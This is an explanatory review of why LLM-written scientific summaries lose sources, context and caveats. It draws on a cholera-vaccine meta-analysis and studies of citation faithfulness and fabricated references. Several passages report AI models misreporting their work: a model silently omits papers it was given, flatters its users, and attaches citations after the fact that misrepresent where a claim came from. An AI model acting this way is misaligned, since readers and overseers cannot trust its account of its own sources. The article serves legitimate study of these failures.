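# Reliability of scientific reviews written by language models: untraceable numbers, missing context and unstated limitations

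## What must a scientific summary say before a reader can check it?

A scientific review gathers the results of earlier studies on a question and says what they show together. Doctors, officials and researchers depend on reviews because few of them can read every paper on a subject. Since about 2022, some reviews and summaries have been written by large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on text to predict what comes next. An LLM can summarise a single paper or produce a literature review, usually in fluent and confident prose. How far a reader can rely on the result depends a good deal on whether the reader can trace each number to the study it came from and whether the text reports how weak that study might be.

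In November 2022, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, an LLM trained on scientific papers and reference works. It withdrew the demo three days later, after it gave users plausible nonsense and invented references. Google released a product called Deep Research in December 2024, and OpenAI released one with the same name in February 2025. These tools run many searches, pass the results to an LLM and return a report with citations.

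Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, count these products among the tools already available for reviewing. They also say that a full systematic review takes 67 weeks of intensive work on average, which explains much of the tools' appeal. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes software agents that go further. These agents split a goal into subtasks, search the literature, run code, revise the plan when a step fails and write up the results.

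### From a single study to a meta-analysis

A primary study collects new data. The strongest kind for testing a treatment is usually the randomised controlled trial, which randomly assigns participants to receive either the treatment or a comparison, such as a placebo. Apart from the treatment, the two groups should then differ only by chance.

A narrative review describes such studies in whatever order the author chooses. *Oral Cholera Vaccine Efficacy and Effectiveness* (Song, Lim and colleagues, 2021), for instance, goes through the cholera vaccines one by one and explains what each trial contributed. Such a review can contain a lot of expert judgement, but it need not record how the author searched or why they left a paper out. Without that record, nobody else can repeat the selection.

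Systematic reviewers settle the question and the rules before they look at the results. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* (Tu, Farina and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual scheme, PICOS, which stands for population, intervention, comparator, outcomes and study design. Reviewers exclude any study that fails one of these criteria. The rest of this section uses the systematic review *Oral killed cholera vaccines for preventing cholera* (Saif-Ur-Rahman, Mamun and colleagues, 2024) as its example. The reviewers searched five databases and two trial registers. They found 1,319 records, removed 493 duplicates, read 28 reports in full and kept 12, which described five trials. An appendix lists their search terms, so readers can repeat the search to check the selection.

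A meta-analysis is the statistical step that often follows. It turns each study's result into an effect size, a number expressing how much two groups differ, and then averages the effect sizes, normally giving more weight to more precise studies. Some systematic reviews contain no meta-analysis, for example because the studies are too different to average.

### One result, taken apart

Saif-Ur-Rahman and colleagues published their review through Cochrane, an international non-profit that specialises in systematic reviews of health care. One vaccine they assessed is Dukoral, a drink containing killed cholera bacteria and a harmless part of the cholera toxin. For two doses, with or without a booster, they report a risk ratio of 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.65) from 2 trials with 16,423 participants, and rate the evidence as high-certainty. The summary table labels the result "2 years".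 Polzak and colleagues reprint the passage when describing MedEvidence, their test of LLMs against systematic reviews.

The risk in a group is the number of people who fell ill divided by the number who could have done so. The lower number is the denominator. A risk ratio divides the risk in the vaccinated group by the risk in the placebo group, so 0.24 means that vaccinated people had about a quarter of the risk. To get vaccine efficacy, one subtracts the ratio from 1:

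- estimate: 1 − 0.24 = 0.76, or 76%
- lower limit: 1 − 0.65 = 0.35, or 35%
- upper limit: 1 − 0.08 = 0.92, or 92%

The 95% confidence interval shows how precise the estimate is. If investigators repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would include the true value. This result is compatible with a vaccine efficacy of 35% and with one of 92%, which would justify rather different vaccination campaigns.

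Follow-up is the period over which the investigators count cases, and the "2 years" in the table needs its footnote because only one of the two trials ran that long. In *Protective efficacy of oral whole-cell/recombinant-B-subunit cholera vaccine*, Sanchez, Vasquez and colleagues (1994) followed Peruvian army recruits for an average of 18 weeks and found an efficacy of 86%. The longer trial, in a community on the outskirts of Lima, on its own gives a risk ratio of 0.39, or an efficacy of 61%. The 76% lies between these two quite different results and is not the efficacy found in either trial.

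The 61% covers only the second season of a two-year trial. In *Two-Year Study of the Protective Efficacy of the Oral Whole Cell … Vaccine in Peru*, Taylor, Cárdenas and colleagues (2000) gave two doses, watched for cholera through one season, gave a booster ten months after the first course and watched through a second season. In the first season they found cholera in 17 vaccinated people and 16 placebo recipients, an efficacy of −4%. In the second season, after three doses, the counts were 13 and 32. Over both seasons there were 30 cases against 48, a reduction of roughly 40%. Neither Dukoral trial in the review tested two doses alone for two years.

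Song and colleagues report that critics thought the failure in the first season could have been a false negative caused by the trial's design and its surveillance for cholera. The investigators' explanation was that their participants were younger than the recruits and responded less well to the strain then circulating. The trial data do not show which explanation is right.

All of these figures are relative because they compare one group's risk with the other's. The absolute difference depends on the baseline risk, which is the risk without the vaccine. Dividing the counts from the two trials by the group sizes in the Cochrane review gives the following results.

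| Trial | Cholera, placebo group | Cholera, vaccine group | Reported efficacy | Fewer cases per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits, about 18 weeks | 14 of 716 | 2 of 710 | 86% | 17 |
| Community, second season | 32 of 7,403 | 13 of 7,594 | 61% | 2.6 |

Preventing one case took about 60 vaccinations among the recruits and about 380 in the community, not counting any protection vaccinated people give their neighbours. The absolute benefits therefore differ more than sixfold, while the efficacies differ by 25 percentage points. Saif-Ur-Rahman and colleagues mention in their discussion that the absolute reduction was small, but their summary tables have no column for baseline risk, so a reader has to look it up in the trials.

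### Bias and certainty

A large effect with a narrow confidence interval is still unreliable if the trial was badly run. Risk of bias is the chance that flaws in a study's design or conduct have distorted its result. If staff can foresee who will get the vaccine next, they may steer healthier people towards it. If the people diagnosing cholera know who was vaccinated, they may look harder for it in the unvaccinated. Results also shift when more participants drop out of one group than the other, or when investigators publish only favourable outcomes.

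Saif-Ur-Rahman and colleagues rated each trial as low, unclear or high risk on various points. Neither Dukoral trial received a "high" rating, but several ratings were "unclear", including those for allocation concealment in the recruits' trial and random sequence generation in the community trial. The reason noted beside those ratings is "Nothing mentioned". The reviewers could not tell whether the investigators had done these things badly or had merely not reported them.

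Certainty of evidence applies to the whole body of studies behind one result. Cochrane authors rate it with GRADE, a scheme with four levels:

- High: the authors are very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate.
- Moderate: the true effect is probably close to the estimate, but it may be substantially different.
- Low: the true effect may be substantially different.
- Very low: the true effect is probably substantially different.

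Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, indirectness (the studies involved different people or treatments from those in question), imprecision, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished.

The "high" rating for Dukoral is open to argument. I², a common measure of inconsistency, is the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain. The review reports an I² of 96% for the two Dukoral trials and 95% for two doses of another vaccine, Shanchol, at two years, but the reviewers lowered only the Shanchol rating, to moderate, because of inconsistency. They write that the Dukoral trials had some limitations in design or execution which "did not impact the outcome", but do not explain why they treated the inconsistency differently. A reader can object to this only because the review reports both I² values and both ratings.

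### "The vaccine cuts cholera by 76%"

Suppose a summary reduces all this to "the vaccine cuts cholera by 76%." That sentence is short and easy to remember, but it leaves out seven pieces of information.

| Missing | What the review and its trials supply | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Dukoral, against placebo | Two doses of Shanchol gave 37% at one year and 80% at five |
| Dose | Two doses, plus a booster in one trial | In the community trial, −4% before the booster and 61% after it |
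| Follow-up | About five months in one trial, two years in the other | Nobody can tell how long protection lasts |
| Population | Adult male recruits; residents aged 2 to 65 | In the community trial, efficacy was 72% in people over 15, against 61% overall |
| Precision | 35% to 92% | The bare figure looks exact |
| Certainty | High, by the reviewers' rating | The reader cannot weigh the figure against others, or dispute the rating |
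| Baseline risk | About 20 or 4 cases per 1,000 placebo recipients | The benefit could be large or slight |

The sentence also doesn't say what counted as "cholera". The reviewers counted people whose stool culture confirmed the disease. Among the recruits, the vaccine had no clear effect on infections without symptoms (42%, with an interval from −96% to 85%), so the sentence would mislead a reader who took it to be about the spread of the bacterium.

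Searching for the figure does not reliably lead back to its source. *Protection against cholera from killed whole-cell oral cholera vaccines* (Bi, Ferreras and colleagues, 2017) also reports 76%, with an interval of 62% to 85%. This is the average effectiveness of two doses of killed oral vaccines in observational studies, which measure protection in ordinary use outside trials. The average from randomised trials was 58%. A reader who meets "76%" with no source could find this review and wrongly conclude that they had verified the sentence.

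Human writers also leave out context. Käypä hoito's *Oral vaccines for preventing cholera* (2024), an evidence summary for Finnish clinical guidelines, reproduces the Dukoral result with its risk ratio, interval and number of participants. It includes the phrase "at two-year follow-up" but omits that one of the two trials lasted five months, so a careful doctor would believe that both had lasted two years.

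The stripped sentence shows three defects that recur in summaries written by LLMs. The first is a *number without provenance*, which has no record of the study, table, group and analysis it came from, so the reader can't trace it. The second is a *finding without context*, which lacks the people, dose, comparison, outcome or period to which the result applies. Even with a correct citation to the Cochrane review, "the vaccine cuts cholera by 76%" leaves most readers believing something that neither trial found.

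The remaining defect, a *review without a statement of bias or limitations*, concerns the whole text. A useful statement is specific enough to show a reader why the average might be off. Bi and colleagues, for example, write that they had few studies, that these differed in design, length of follow-up, type of vaccine and setting, and that they could not fully control for each factor. Reporting guidelines for systematic reviews recommend a passage on limitations, but such a passage can still omit the most important ones. The one in the plain-language summary of the Cochrane review mentions only that nobody had tested certain other vaccines, and omits the five-month trial and the disagreement between the two Dukoral results.

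### False, or impossible to check

Whether a statement can be checked is a separate question from whether it is true. "Two doses of Dukoral protected 76% of people in the Lima community trial" is false, and anyone can find that out by opening the trial report. "The vaccine cuts cholera by 76%" may accurately report a real result, but it doesn't name the study, so readers, editors and other reviewers can't check or correct it. If an LLM wrote the sentence, there may be no author to ask which study the figure came from.

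Full provenance does not make a number right. It lets other people discover that it is wrong, and the 0.24 is itself an example. To average risk ratios, reviewers work with their logarithms and need a standard error for each trial, a measure of how much its result could vary by chance. Tu and colleagues give the usual formula for the variance, the square of the standard error: for each group, take 1 divided by the number of cases, subtract 1 divided by the number of people, and add the two results. For the recruits:

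√(1/2 − 1/710 + 1/14 − 1/716) ≈ 0.75

For the trial in recruits, the Cochrane review uses a standard error of 0.15. A value that small is not plausible with only two cases among the vaccinated recruits. Sanchez and colleagues reported an interval from 37% to 97% for this trial, while the interval in the review's chart is equivalent to 81% to 90%. For the community trial, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.33, but the review uses 0.13.

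The likely cause is that the reviewers entered standard errors for the efficacy as though they were standard errors for the logarithm of the risk ratio. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard errors, so dividing the width of each trial's efficacy interval by 3.92 gives the standard error of the efficacy. The results are (0.97 − 0.37) ÷ 3.92 = 0.15 for one trial and (0.79 − 0.28) ÷ 3.92 = 0.13 for the community trial, which match the two values in the review.

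With standard errors from the formula, the same averaging method gives a risk ratio of about 0.3 and an interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.74, or an efficacy of about 70% with limits near 26% and 88%. I² falls from 96% to under 40%, because two imprecise trials can differ this much largely by chance. On these figures the vaccine still works, but the lower limit is less reassuring and the dispute over inconsistency mostly disappears. Anyone can repeat the calculation with the case counts in the two trial abstracts and the group sizes in the review, but not with the phrase "cuts cholera by 76%" alone.

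## Why do language models state findings without their sources or caveats?

A deep-research tool searches for, selects, shortens and rewrites text, and each step can separate a finding from its source or its caveats. For example, a community trial of Dukoral near Lima found an efficacy of −4% in the first season and 61% in the second. If someone asks such a tool how well the vaccine works, its review may give only the 61% figure, even though the trial report contains what a careful answer needs.

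### From search results to finished report

Most of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component fetches documents for the model to write from, so it doesn't rely on memory alone. The tool turns the question into search phrases and ranks the results. If a guideline summary ranks first, the model may never receive the trial report, and the −4% can be lost before the model starts writing.

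*Leveraging LLMs for Semi-Automatic Corpus Filtration in Systematic Literature Reviews* (2025) examined the next step, screening, by having several models vote on whether papers belonged in a review, using only titles and abstracts. One small model, Llama 3 8B, wrongly included 774 papers, and a newer version wrongly included 98. These extra papers do limited harm because someone can remove them later. A paper whose relevant result appears only in the body is a harder problem, because even a perfect model can't find that result in the abstract.

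A model that reads only the abstract can also miss caveats, because authors have only a few hundred words there and tend to use them for the main result. Even in a full report, the caveat may be separated from the number, as with the footnote to "2 years" in the Cochrane table.

Tools that do use the full text often split it into short passages. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) split documents into passages of roughly 100 tokens, or about 75 English words, and gave the model five per question. A passage that short could include the 61% while the −4% falls in the next one.

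In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran three open-source deep-research systems on 20 questions. They sampled sentences from each component's output and compared them with the text the component had received. They counted a sentence as a mistake if the input did not fully support it, if it relied on uncited input, or if it had lost some or all of its citations.

| System | One page at a time | Notes drawing on several pages | Final writing step |
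|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 3.8% (extracts) | 70.8% | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | 6.4% (extracts), 0.9% (summaries) | 46.6% | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 14.9% (summaries) | 50.0% | 92.5% |

Components make many more mistakes when they combine pages. In AI-Q's notes, 79% of the mistakes were statements that the input did not fully support, and these made up more than half of all the sentences sampled from the notes. AI-Q uses a weaker model for the notes than for the final report, and Hirsch and colleagues think this explains part of the pattern. It can't be the whole explanation, because TrajectoryKit runs the same small model at every step and its mistake rate still rises from 15% to 93%.

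These figures come from general web research, and the model that judged the sentences agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample of 50. The low rates for extracts also understate the problem, because an extract passed if the full page supported it. For example, "61% in the second season" would pass even though it omits the failure in the first season.

Language models lose sources mostly while writing the final report. Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's finished reports to this step. About 70% of the errors made there were citation faults, in which the input supported the sentence but the model had used uncited material or left out some or all of the citations. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the ID numbers of the tool's own notes, which are useless to readers, instead of the original documents.

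Length limits leave even less room for sources and caveats. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for a 1,500-word review of 31 papers on how food systems become more sustainable, or about 48 words per paper. Claude left out 11 of the papers without saying so, and one of the researchers spent eight hours finding and filling the gaps. The corrected review was about 3,300 words long.

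A review can cite a number correctly but omit the context needed to interpret it. Claude's review correctly reported, with a citation, that nature conservation provides less than 10% of income for 81% of participating Dutch farms, then questioned whether market-based sustainability is viable. The cited paper gives these figures in discussing how essential subsidies have been in keeping farmers involved.

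Other sentences described what a paper was about without giving its results. Lahlou and colleagues suspect this comes from abstracts, which in the social sciences often set out the problem and the method but not the findings. They also blame the word limit. Both explanations are plausible, but they didn't test either one separately and couldn't see which parts of each paper the model had used.

### The papers that go in

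The same project shows how much a review depends on which papers are selected. Lahlou and colleagues began with 280 papers. Two of the researchers agreed on the 31 most relevant, and Claude's ratings produced a second set of 31. Only six papers appeared in both sets. Claude then wrote a review from each set, using the same prompt.

The model wrote a politically neutral review from its own selection of papers, built around the field's dominant theory, which explains change by innovations that grow in small niches and then spread. It wrote a critical review from the researchers' selection, about power, inequality and the legacy of colonial trade, and listed objections to the dominant theory without explaining the theory. Nobody had asked for either orientation. The neutral review called for future research on power and on poorer countries, although other papers among the 280 had already done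 a good deal of it.

The researchers' selection included more work from outside the dominant Western research community, and Lahlou and colleagues think this explains why the two reviews differed. They compared only one review from each selection, and they acknowledge that the same prompt can produce different text each time, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the differences between the reviews match the content of the papers closely enough that chance seems unlikely to explain all of them. A reader who saw only one of the reviews could not tell that a different selection of papers could have led to a different review.

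The studies a model selects also vary when it answers without searching. Qi and Pan (2026), in *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine*, asked three models to name three key trials of immunotherapy for advanced lung cancer, using only what they had learned in training. Over five runs, ChatGPT-4o named KEYNOTE-024 every time but KEYNOTE-042 only twice. Someone who asked once would get a confidently worded list, with no sign that the next one might be different.

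### What training stores and rewards

Next-word training does not label each fact with its source. The model learns a study's name as it learns any other text, and can link the name to a result if the two often appear near each other.

This can work well for famous studies. In the lung-cancer test, Qi and Pan found that the three models gave 96% to 100% of the checkable facts correctly and that every reference was traceable. Models can therefore sometimes link a fact to its source. But these were landmark trials that thousands of documents discuss, so the result is weak evidence of how models would handle a small trial that few people cite.

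There is a mathematical reason to expect trouble with rarer facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare writing valid statements with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. A model that can't tell a true date from a false one can't reliably write only true dates. For a model that has had only next-word training, they prove that, approximately:

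error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting

The exact version subtracts two terms. One is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, and the other is small when the model's probabilities match how often things occur. If sorting is pure guesswork, it fails half the time, and the bound on writing errors approaches 100%.

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of people who dropped out of one group in an obscure trial is a similar kind of fact, although Kalai and colleagues did not study trial data.

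Developers then train the model further, and they could teach it to answer "I don't know" more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, so a model that guesses will score higher on average than one that abstains. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

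They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. If a model's confidence is 60%, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points, so abstaining is better. Guessing improves the expected score only when confidence exceeds the threshold.

The arithmetic is sound, but Kalai and colleagues did not train models under the two scoring rules and compare the results. Their argument also explains invented figures better than missing caveats, because a review that correctly reports 61% but omits the season contains no guess. Extending the argument to caveats requires assuming that tests don't reward them either, which is likely wherever a grader checks only a short final answer.

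Preference training may be another cause. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model to produce more answers like the ones they chose. If people favour fluent and confident answers, the model may learn to leave out hedges. However, Kalai and colleagues cite work in which preference training reduced some false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

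Lahlou and colleagues blame this kind of training for the blandness of the first review and for Claude's later flattery. When they showed Claude their edited version, it praised their version and criticised its own. They then asked it to improve both texts, and its drafts became steadily more political. One was 8,847 words long, when they had expected about 3,760. The drafts also developed an idea called the "transformation paradox". Saadi Lahlou had coined it while editing and it came from none of the papers, but a reader could easily have taken it for an established concept.

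This shows that a review can include a user's own words without attributing them to the user, but not that preference training was the cause. The conversation was already full of critical prose by then, and a model might continue in that style whatever its training. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the exercise with a version of the model that had no preference training.

### Citation after the fact

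Some systems search for supporting documents only after the model has written its answer, so their citations can't record where the statements came from, although they appear to. Even when a model writes text and citations together, it may produce a statement from what it learned in training and attach whichever passage fits.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between correct and faithful citations. A citation is *correct* if the cited document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document also influenced what the model wrote. The paper uses the term "post-rationalization" for when a model answers from memory and then finds a supporting document.

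A correct but unfaithful citation can mislead readers about how the model used the source, even though the source supports the claim. A model might reproduce "76%" from its training and attach the Cochrane review, which supports the figure. The reader would reasonably assume that the review's footnotes and ratings had shaped the sentence, although the model hadn't used them.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that Cohere built for retrieval. They had it answer questions from five passages, then copied a few words from its answer into a different passage and ran it again. The model now cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% when it was random.

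The 55% means little. Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with a smaller model and added a control in which they planted nothing. Passages the model had already cited for another statement naturally appeared among its citations every time. For relevant but uncited passages, the effect was real but smaller, between 2.9% and 14.8% depending on the set of questions. The model and the scoring both differed from those in the original experiment, so the drop from 57% is not evidence that models have improved.

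In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the article about Ledger was still available to it. They also tested three versions of the model that other developers had trained further with rewards for correct answers. None of these cited clearly more faithfully than the original, though the experiment could have missed a change of less than about seven percentage points.

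van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model for the cause. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's tendency to open a citation bracket instead of ending the sentence.

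Van Dort and Heuss studied one small language model and found that its decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors. When they strengthened the components involved in citing, the model restored over 90% of the citations it had wrongly omitted, and its answers hardly changed. This suggests that citing and answering are at least partly separate processes, but the conclusion is provisional because they tested only one model and did not trace how it produced its answers.

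Planted words and internal values give only indirect evidence of where a statement came from. *Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a more direct test, which is to change a value throughout the retrieved passages and run the model again. If every passage now gives the vaccine's efficacy as 48% and the model still writes 61%, the figure came from the model's memory. Comparing the original sentence with its source could not show this, because both give 61%.

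### What better retrieval can fix

Better retrieval can supply a trial report that the first search missed and give the model a text to use in place of a half-remembered figure, but the model may still see too little of that text. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small model with 400 characters of each source and then with 1,500. The share of its cited statements that the source supported rose from 45% to 58%. At 1,500 characters, the share was still 58% when the model was given the correct sources directly. Better search would have improved coverage instead, since the reports cited only about 40% of the relevant evidence. The experiment measured support and not caveats, but it is the closest test of the idea that short extracts make reviews less reliable.

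How the tool passes on what it finds also matters. When Hirsch and colleagues replaced AI-Q's error-prone notes with the original extracts, the share of statements supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, but the quality score for the reports barely changed. Each percentage has a standard error of about four points, so the improvement is promising but not certain. Simply instructing the final model not to use uncited information produced almost the same gain.

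Kalai and colleagues point out that when a language model can search for sources, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing whenever the search finds no clear answer.

Retrieving more pages can even create false confidence. The Cochrane review, the Finnish guideline summary and the paper by Polzak and colleagues all contain the risk ratio of 0.24 for Dukoral. A tool that found all three might treat them as three confirmations, although they repeat a single doubtful calculation.

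*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether language models mistake repetition for independent support, using 100 invented cases in which several pages repeated a claim from one weak source. Seven models made this mistake in 29% to 96% of cases, while five others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, made it in at most 5%. Two of those five, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, did much worse in a separate test where every page had the same neutral style and only the citations showed that the pages shared a source.

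Jiao and colleagues then gave the worst-performing model a map of which page cited which, but it still made the mistake in 22 of 30 cases. It made no such mistakes when they told it outright what the map implied about the pages' origin.

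## Do the cited papers exist and support what is said?

A citation lets a reader verify a claim only if the cited paper exists and supports it. A *fabricated reference* cites a publication that doesn't exist, while an *unsupported statement* cites a real source that doesn't say it. Software can search a database to check whether a paper exists, but finding an unsupported statement requires reading the source. As a result, researchers have checked whether more than 100 million references exist, but they have checked far fewer statements for support.

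### Citing from memory

The early tests used chatbots without a search tool. *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli, 2024) tested three models on 11 systematic reviews about the rotator cuff, a group of muscles and tendons in the shoulder. It gave the models each review's inclusion criteria and asked for studies that met them. It counted a reference as fabricated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong.

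| Model | Fabricated | Also in the human review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55 of 139 (39.6%) | 13 |
| GPT-4 | 34 of 119 (28.6%) | 16 |
| Bard (now Gemini) | 95 of 104 (91.4%) | 0 |

The last column matters more to a reviewer. Of the 85 GPT-4 references that passed the test, only 16 were studies the human reviewers had included. GPT-4 found about one in seven of the studies it should have found, so the review would still have been poor without the fabricated references.

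Tang, Duan and Cai (2025), in *Large Language Models for Automated Literature Review*, ran a much larger test with 1,105 articles from the Annual Reviews journals. They gave five models each article's title and keywords and asked for ten relevant papers. In a separate task, the models wrote a 1,000-word review with ten citations. The researchers counted a reference as real if its title and one other detail, or three details other than the title, matched a paper in the Semantic Scholar database.

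| Model | Real references, list only | Real references, with a review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.6% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.3% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | 21.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 12.3% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.5% | 4.9% |

Tang and colleagues think writing the review helped the models because the text and the references constrain each other. But the models also received the published article's abstract for this task, which may have led them to cite real papers. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

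When GPT-5 was later given articles from 2025, 20.6% of the references it listed were real, or 26.4% when it also wrote a review. The model may not be worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at listing real references, because the 2025 articles appeared after GPT-5's training data ended, whereas the older models may have seen the 2023 articles and their reference lists.

The real references were mostly to highly cited papers, averaging between about 650 and 2,300 citations depending on the model and discipline. Tang and colleagues also report that models were more accurate in disciplines where these averages were higher, with correlations of 0.40 for Claude and 0.51 for DeepSeek. However, those correlations come from only six disciplines, and both turn negative when mathematics is excluded.

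Newer models still invent references when they can't search. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it. Across 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. The share was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026.

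Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and fabricated 13.0%, so which model looks better depends on whether refusals count in the denominator. At the other extreme, the small model Ministral 3B fabricated 98.4% of its references.

A citation to a real paper can still contain false details. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each named a real paper with a working identifier in about 77% of responses. Opus gave the right authors for 78.7% of those papers and Sonnet for only 28.7%. When the author list was wrong, the models usually got the first author right and invented the co-authors. One model gave the exact title of a heart study with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics.

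These rates may be higher than in everyday use, because 50 of the 69 passages came from places in published papers where Topaz and colleagues had already found a fabricated reference. Some of those passages may have no real paper that fits. They also did not test whether the real papers supported the passages.

### Fabricated references in print

Tests of models don't show how many invented references reach readers, because authors can catch them before publication. Two audits in 2026 looked at finished papers instead.

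*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter in The Lancet, examined 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. The study checked references that carried a PubMed identifier, the number the PubMed database gives each article. Software compared the details in each reference with those listed under its number. It then removed formatting errors, with help from an LLM, and searched four databases for the titles that still looked wrong. A reference counted as fabricated if none of the four had it.

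An analysis of 97.1 million references found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and reached one in 277 between January and mid-February 2026. The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a news report from a research centre at the University of Minnesota.

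In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from PubMed Central and the preprint archives arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. They first searched for each title in a large index and found 95.1% of them. They then used an LLM to remove entries that were not academic works and repair garbled titles, and resolved many of the rest by searching Google Scholar.

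Some genuine references fail such a search because of a misprint or an obscure journal. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before LLMs came into wide use, rather than labelling individual references as fabricated. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. Assuming the trend continued to December, they estimate 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

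| | Lancet audit | Four-archive audit |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Biomedical, open access | Biomedical papers, plus preprints from many fields |
| Period | January 2023 to February 2026 | January 2020 to August 2025 |
| Left out | References without a PubMed number | Works that are not academic |
| Counts | Individual references that no database has | The rise in unmatched references |
| Total | 4,046 found in about three years | 146,932 estimated for one year |

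The wider range of papers explains only part of the gap, because the results also differ within PubMed Central. In the last quarter of 2025, the Lancet audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 13 per 100,000 references. Zhao and colleagues estimated 270 per 100,000 for August 2025, about twenty times as many.

The PubMed number is probably the main reason. An invented paper has no number of its own, so the Lancet audit could detect it only if the reference gave another paper's number. The audit left out the 23% of references with no number. Most of these were websites, books and reports, but many invented papers would be among them, and the filters may have removed others. Human reviewers confirmed 91% of a sample of 500 detections, but Topaz and colleagues did not measure how many fabricated references their method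 missed.

The larger estimate attributes the whole rise to LLMs, so it would also include anything else that made references harder to match after 2022, such as delays in indexing very recent papers. But the method accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, so an invented reference that several authors have copied could pass as real. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries are becoming more common. The 4,046 is best read as a minimum and the 146,932 as a rough indication of scale.

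The Lancet audit did not establish what caused the increase. The rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with LLMs would have started to appear, given the usual publication delays. But CIDRAP reports that the researchers also mention changes in journal indexing and the activity of paper mills, which sell fraudulent or poor manuscripts. For example, 11 papers by the same two authors in one surgical journal together had 15 fabricated references on unrelated topics.

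Zhao and colleagues come closer to identifying a cause. They found that arXiv papers with more signs of LLM writing in their abstracts also had more unmatched references, and that the same was true across subfields, with a correlation of 0.44. This link may not be causal, since authors in a hurry might both use a chatbot and skip checking their references. But LLMs are still the most likely explanation for much of the rise, because they are known to produce this kind of error.

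Most affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, which makes them easy to miss. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), an announcement from the Lancet team's university, reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Some of the fabricated references had already reached systematic reviews.

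### Checking what the source says

SourceCheckup is an automated test of whether sources support medical answers. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, describe how it works:

1. GPT-4 writes a question from a web page. The researchers used 1,200 pages, split equally between the Mayo Clinic's pages for patients, the doctors' reference UpToDate and a medical forum on Reddit.
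2. The model under test answers the question and lists its sources.
3. GPT-4 splits the answer into single statements. A sentence giving one percentage for men and another for women becomes two statements.
4. A program downloads the sources.
5. GPT-4 compares every statement with every source in the answer. The statement counts as supported if at least one source contains the evidence.

To test the last step, three doctors judged 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the doctors in 88% of cases, a higher rate than the doctors' average agreement with one another. A doctor also checked 330 of the extracted statements and found all of them in the original answers, although GPT-4 had failed to extract six others.

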